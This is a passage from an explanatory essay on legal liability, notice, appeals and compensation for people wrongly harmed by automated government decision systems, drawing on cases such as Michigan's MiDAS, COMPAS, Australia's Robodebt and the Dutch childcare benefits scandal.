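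Developers know the training data and the test results, and one correction can protect the claimants of all their customers. But they don't choose a deployer's threshold or staffing, and the law covers only some of the harm they cause. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026, allow claims for injury and damaged property but not for purely financial loss or discrimination alone. Someone whose benefits stopped because of a biased model would need another legal route. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

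Deployers choose the system, decide what happens after it flags a case, and hold the public power that gives the decision its effect. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, Sill (2026) calls for agencies to be held enforceably accountable for vendors' AI as well as their own. But some agencies can't inspect what they buy. The Federation of American Scientists warns that poorly resourced agencies, including those whose tools most affect people on low incomes, may struggle to build the necessary safeguards.

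The deployer should probably answer to the affected person first, then recover the money from the developer if the developer was at fault. Carol shouldn't have to find out which fault stopped her payment before anyone repays her. If the agency had signed a contract that limits the developer's liability, taxpayers would bear the cost, so the agency has a reason to negotiate better terms.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

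People can't contest a decision they don't know about. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the MiDAS software to accuse people of fraud, often without a human check. The agency sent many notices to online accounts that people no longer used. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. OMB's seven practices include appeals but no general duty to disclose that AI was involved.

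A notice is much more useful if it gives reasons. If Carol learns that irregular pay raised her score, she can send payslips, but if she is told only that her claim is "high risk", she has to guess what to send. Reasons also expose wrong inputs, such as the dogs' prescriptions counted in one patient's NarxCare score, because the affected person is often the only one who would recognise the mistake.

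A bad score is much harder to contest when the inputs are correct. When Eric Loomis objected that he could not see how COMPAS weighed his answers, Wisconsin's Supreme Court replied that he could at least check the answers. California's procedure for disputing risk scores is similarly limited. The state's prison service scores prisoners from 1 to 5 on their risk of reoffending, using factors such as age, gender and criminal record, and a 5 excludes them from certain re-entry programmes. A prisoner who disputes the automated score must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record, because the prison service cannot change the score. This procedure offers no remedy if the record is correct but the formula treats the prisoner unfairly.

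Californians who are denied unemployment benefits have a better route to redress because they can appeal to an administrative law judge. A judge who examines the evidence afresh can correct a false positive whether it came from biased data, use in a new setting or a misread score, but a reviewer who only confirms that the screen showed "high risk" will not.

Even successful appeals rarely fix the system. In Australia, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled for recipients in several Robodebt cases in 2017, finding that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge the rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish them. The scheme continued for two more years.

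The number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong. Suppose an office stops 1,000 payments because of flags, and 850 of the claimants are honest, as in the earlier example of a fraud tool running on ordinary claims. If one in ten honest claimants appeals and 80 percent of them win, the office reverses 68 decisions. Counting only those reversals gives an error rate of about 7 percent, but the true rate is 85 percent, and 782 honest people are still without their money.

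### People whom redress does not reach

The people who don't appeal are unlikely to be a random sample, because an appeal takes time, documents and some confidence with official language, and the people most dependent on a benefit may have the least of these. Robodebt made appealing harder by expecting people to find payslips that were sometimes years old, even though the department was claiming the debt. Angela Lipps relied on a lawyer to produce her bank records. Agencies can reduce the burden by fetching records they already have access to, paying for independent advice and accepting appeals by phone.

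Some people harmed by an AI system have no decision to appeal. A patient whose sepsis a model misses never receives a notice, and a caller who waits longer because police are answering gunshot alerts has no reason to connect the delay to the alert system. Only monitoring or research on the whole system can find such harms. The same is often true of discrimination, since each claimant sees their own result but not how the system treats other groups.

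The timing of redress matters as much as access to it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cuts off someone's welfare payments, because a person without other income can't wait for a later correction. The ruling protects existing recipients better than new applicants like Carol. An agency could extend the principle to applicants by making provisional payments while it checks a flag, though it would lose some money to fraud.

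Repaying a missing benefit doesn't compensate for the harm caused by losing it. Five weeks' housing support won't cover late fees or undo an eviction. After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government offered each parent it recognised as a victim at least €30,000, without first requiring proof of every loss. A flat payment is inexact, and some families lost far more, but it spares people another long investigation by the state that wrongly accused them. When an agency confirms a systematic error, it should look for everyone affected instead of waiting for them to complain. Michigan's review included people who had never appealed, and the state refunded about $21 million.
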